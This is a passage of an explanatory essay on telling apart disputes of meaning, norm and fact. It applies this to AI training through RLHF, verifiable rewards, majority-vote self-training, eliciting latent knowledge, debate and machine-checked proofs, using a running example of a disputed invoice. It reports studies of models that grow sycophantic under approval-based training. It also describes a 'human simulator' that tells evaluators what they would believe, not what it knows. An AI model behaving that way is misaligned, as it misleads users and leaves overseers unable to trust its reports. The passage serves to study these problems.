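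An assistant should still often defer to people about their own lives, and principled changes of mind are not always easy to identify. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their scoring rules contain a judgement about what counts as a good reason. One annotator might count a user's appeal to experience or tradition as a reason, while another might call it pressure. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest reporting how the score varies with the annotators' standards, which would also show disagreement about the norm.

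### Harm, fairness and other mixed cases

Many of the words people argue over don't fit neatly under meaning, norm or fact. Suppose the customer really had paid late and calls the £40 fee unfair, while the assistant calls it fair. Vishwarupe and colleagues, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, point out that two speakers can both use "fairness" while applying different criteria. The customer may mean that a fee should match what the delay cost the firm, while the assistant may mean that every late payer should be treated the same.

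In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers recommends testing such cases by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree. Without "fair", the customer says, "The delay cost you almost nothing," and the assistant says, "Everyone who pays late is charged £40." These statements are compatible, and both are claims of fact that the firm's records could refute. The records might show, for example, that the bookkeeper has quietly waived the fee for larger customers. If both statements are true, the customer and the firm may still disagree about a norm, namely whether equal treatment justifies charging more than the delay cost.

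Questions of meaning, norms and fact are harder to separate in the case of "harm". People who agree that an assistant should avoid harm may disagree about whether an unwelcome but justified fee harms the customer. It does if harm means leaving someone worse off than before, but not if it means leaving them worse off than they had a right to be. Under the second definition, nobody can identify a harm without first deciding what people have a right to. There is also a factual question about the fee's effect, since £40 is trivial to most firms but could be enough to close one that is about to fail.

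Bernard Williams called words such as "cruel" and "brave" *thick* concepts because they both describe and evaluate. Some philosophers think we can always separate the description from the evaluation. Others, including Putnam in his later work, think we can't, because only someone who understands the point of calling things cruel could tell which acts the word covers. If they are right, people who give up the word, as Chalmers's test requires, will sometimes be unable to state their disagreement.

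Even then, the customer and the assistant can make progress without first defining fairness, by checking the records for facts that would change either party's mind. The assistant might stop calling the fee fair if it learned that larger customers never pay it, and the customer might agree that the fee is fair after learning that the firm had to borrow money to cover the delay.

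## Human approval and outside checks as tests of an AI's answers

Developers train an assistant by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the score comes from people's approval, the assistant is learning to meet a consensus standard. The score can instead come from an *outside check*, a test whose result neither party to an agreement can decide, such as consulting a bank record or running code. This trains the assistant towards the correspondence standard, at least on the questions the check covers.

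### Training on approval

Many assistants go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same message, and people compare them in pairs and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to these choices. It gives every answer a score, called its reward. In the usual version, if two answers have rewards *a* and *b*, the model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).
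3. Developers adjust the assistant to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

None of these steps requires anyone to find out whether an answer is true. Someone comparing two answers about the invoice sees only the messages, not the bank account. Approval still matches truth fairly well when the raters know the subject. But raters may also favour an answer because it feels supportive, and a rater who shares the user's misconception will take the correction for a mistake. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that when an answer annoys a user, the user will usually like a reply that gives in best, so the reward model learns to score such replies higher.

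Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when this training makes a model more sycophantic. They assume that the third step reaches its ideal result, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*βr*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user says something false, and the model would have agreed with probability *p* before training. Training changes that probability by

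*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*,

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*βr*) over the agreeing answers, *m*₀ is the average over the correcting answers, and *Z* is the average over all of them. Sycophancy therefore rises on that message if, and only if, *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. When the training pushes only lightly, this means that agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average than corrections do.

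For example, suppose a model agrees 40% of the time when a bookkeeper wrongly calls an invoice unpaid, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the bookkeeper. After training, the model agrees 64% of the time with *β* = 1 and 83% with *β* = 2. A model that had agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 3% and 7%, so training on approval increases false agreement most where the model was unsure to begin with.

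Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a reward model that favours it. The result depends on the average log-odds of their choices, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters compare an agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine vague corrections 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth correction, which quotes the bank statement, 99% of the time. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are then slightly negative, so a reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the corrections a higher average reward than the agreeing answer.

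Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where endorsements had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the rest. Corrections therefore received more approval than endorsements on most questions, but users cannot tell whether theirs is one of the exceptions.

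They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would keep the model at 40%. They prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The trainers also need to know which beliefs are false, because the penalty applies only to those. For the invoice, they would have to check the firm's accounts.

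### Training on checked results

For some tasks, a program can check a model's answers. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The model earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so it cannot pass by being agreeable. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that such a program also stays equally reliable as the model's answers become more sophisticated, whereas a human rater may be unable to follow them.

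An outside check is only as good as its specification. Code, for example, can pass every test and still contain a bug that nobody tested for. Known solutions are also expensive to collect, and they run out in fields where models are as good as the experts who would supply them.

### Training on a model's own majority answer

Researchers have therefore tried to train models without using known solutions. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. The reward is based on consensus, but only among one model's own answers.

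Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a majority vote among a model's answers can be wrong for two reasons. A small sample may miss the model's usual answer by chance, and more samples will fix this. But the usual answer may be wrong, and then more samples make the majority more likely to be wrong. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right only 40% of the time, the majority of 3 answers is right 35% of the time and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Without outside information, nobody can generally tell whether the usual answer is right, because a wrong answer can also win a large and confident majority. Wang and colleagues' improved training method matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it deals only with the effects of chance.

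He and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the correct answers and once with its own majority answers. At first, the majority answers worked as well as the correct ones or better on three separate tests. Later, the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell. Better settings delayed this collapse, but even the most stable ones only held it off for about 1,000 training steps. The collapse happens seemingly because every step makes the most common answer more common, which strengthens the model's initial tendencies. In a smaller experiment that rewarded confidence instead of majority answers, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right on only 3 of 25 problems.

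The method is safer with small sets of problems. Over 600 steps, training remained stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but went wrong on sets of 512 or more. He and colleagues also tried 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to those problems but improved on other tests, perhaps because training on so few problems changes a model only locally.

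*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems, and proposes giving more weight to answers that a tool has verified. But *TRUER* (2026) warns that a verifier trained on majority answers can pick up the majority's mistakes, which would make it no more of an outside check than the majority vote.

A model checking its own work is a less clear case. In the Countdown puzzle, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model was rewarded according to its own verdicts on its solutions. The share of correct solutions kept rising. The verdicts became less accurate for a while, as the model found wrong solutions that it accepted as correct, and then partly recovered. They were mostly of some use because the arithmetic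 is so easy to check.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Some of an AI's answers can't be checked from outside. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. People see the room through a camera, and they would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there or a thief has tampered with the camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after a complicated series of actions, so it presumably has information about this.

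They could train it to answer on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, but two different ways of answering would do equally well. A *direct translator* reports what the AI has worked out about the room, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give the same answers wherever people can check, and differ when the camera misleads. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator will even score better, because it copies those mistakes.

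The same thing could happen with an assistant that can see all the firm's accounts, working for a bookkeeper who sees only the export. As long as customers pay into the main account, both the direct translator and the human simulator answer correctly. When a payment reaches the second account, the direct translator answers "paid", but the human simulator answers "unpaid" because the bookkeeper would conclude that, and the bookkeeper agrees with it.

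Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. They also proved that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, because an honest AI would get the same feedback. This second result means that training cannot guarantee an honest AI, but it does not show that training will usually fail. It also applies only to training that judges an AI by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internals, though the paper offers no solution.

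They also distinguish honesty from truth. An honest AI gives the answer it considers most probable, which may be false. Eliciting what the assistant knew would not have prevented the original mistake about the invoice, because the assistant did not know about the payment either.

Methods for extracting a model's knowledge without human labels have had mixed success. Some search the model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. Performance dropped when the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the two solutions at random. A method can evidently detect which solution the character agrees with instead of which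 is correct. None of the methods reliably handled this or the other difficulties tested, and combining methods helped only somewhat.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, in the hope that it will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The idea is reasonable, but Friedl and colleagues' theorem gives reason to doubt that feedback on behaviour could guarantee this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, now looks for explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour and, according to *Returning to ARC*, wants to use them to detect misalignment. In *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) describes the work so far, on simple computational systems, as preliminary. Anthropic still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

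### Debate between models

Another approach still relies on human approval but tries to make it harder to win with a false answer. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a less informed human judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false answer will be harder to defend than to expose.

In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people judged answers to questions about a story they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text, so the judges had a small outside check. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate's advantage over having the judge answer alone was less consistent when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues reported that people judged disputed claims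 about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one.

Debate can fail when a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many steps that nobody can find the bad one. The honest debater may know the argument is wrong but be unable to show the judge where. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) presented in June 2025, offers a partial remedy. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other has to say how probable each one is. Under certain assumptions, an honest model can then win without needing far more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is, roughly, that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. This is a mathematical result about ideal debaters, and real arguments may not meet its assumptions.

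A debate about the invoice would have been useful only if one side had seen the second account.

### Proofs that few people understand

An outside check can also establish a truth that hardly anyone understands. A *machine-checked proof* is written in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If an AI writes such a proof, mathematicians can be confident of the theorem before any of them understands why it is true.

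Mathematicians faced a version of this problem long before AI could write proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases. Some mathematicians doubted the proof, and others complained that it explained nothing. Georges Gonthier's machine-checked version of 2005 resolved the doubts about correctness but did little to explain why four colours are enough.

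A checker also cannot verify that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. The standard library of Lean, a widely used proof language, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. The proof is valid, but a reader who takes the division sign in its ordinary sense will misunderstand what it proves. People still have to check that their reading of a formal statement matches its definitions, so the problem of apparent agreement remains.

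STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because authors may not understand the papers they submit. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee feared talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. It also worried about the number of submissions. The two previous conferences received about 800 each, while STOC's public list for 2027 contains 1,665.

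STOC now requires a video with every submission. Its *Author Video Instructions* ask an author to spend 20 to 30 minutes on camera explaining the problem, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. The paper itself must still contain the whole proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, even if its theorem is correct.

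The video resembles teachback, since the author has to explain the result and say where it comes from. It is a weaker test because nobody questions the author or asks them to apply the idea to a new case, and they could rehearse a script written by an AI. Five minutes of live questions would probably reveal more about what the author understands.

### Asking the bank, then explaining

Outside checks and teachback can each succeed where the other fails. A machine-checked proof may be correct although its author cannot explain it, and the bookkeeper and the assistant could both explain and derive a false conclusion about the invoice. Success at a joint task might test correctness and shared understanding together. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together, partly because an AI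 can repeat its partner's expressions without sharing a plan or a goal. Solving the puzzle is better evidence of shared understanding than matching words, but partners can coordinate perfectly while meaning different things, as they did in the signalling game.

For the invoice, it makes sense to start with the outside check. Once the assistant has searched every account on the bank's list and found the payment, the late fee is ruled out, whatever either of them thought before. They still need to agree on what they are looking for, because matching payments only by amount might turn up another customer's transfer of the same sum.

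Suppose the assistant now reports only that the invoice is paid. The bookkeeper has the right answer, but may download the same export next month and accuse somebody else. So the bookkeeper should explain to the assistant what went wrong. "The bank's file had a mistake in it" would show that the bookkeeper misunderstood, because every line in the file was accurate. "The file covers one account and we have two" is the right explanation. The assistant can test the bookkeeper's understanding with a new case, such as an invoice with no matching payment in either account. The bookkeeper should answer that it is probably unpaid, provided the bank's list of accounts is complete and the customer didn't pay some other way.
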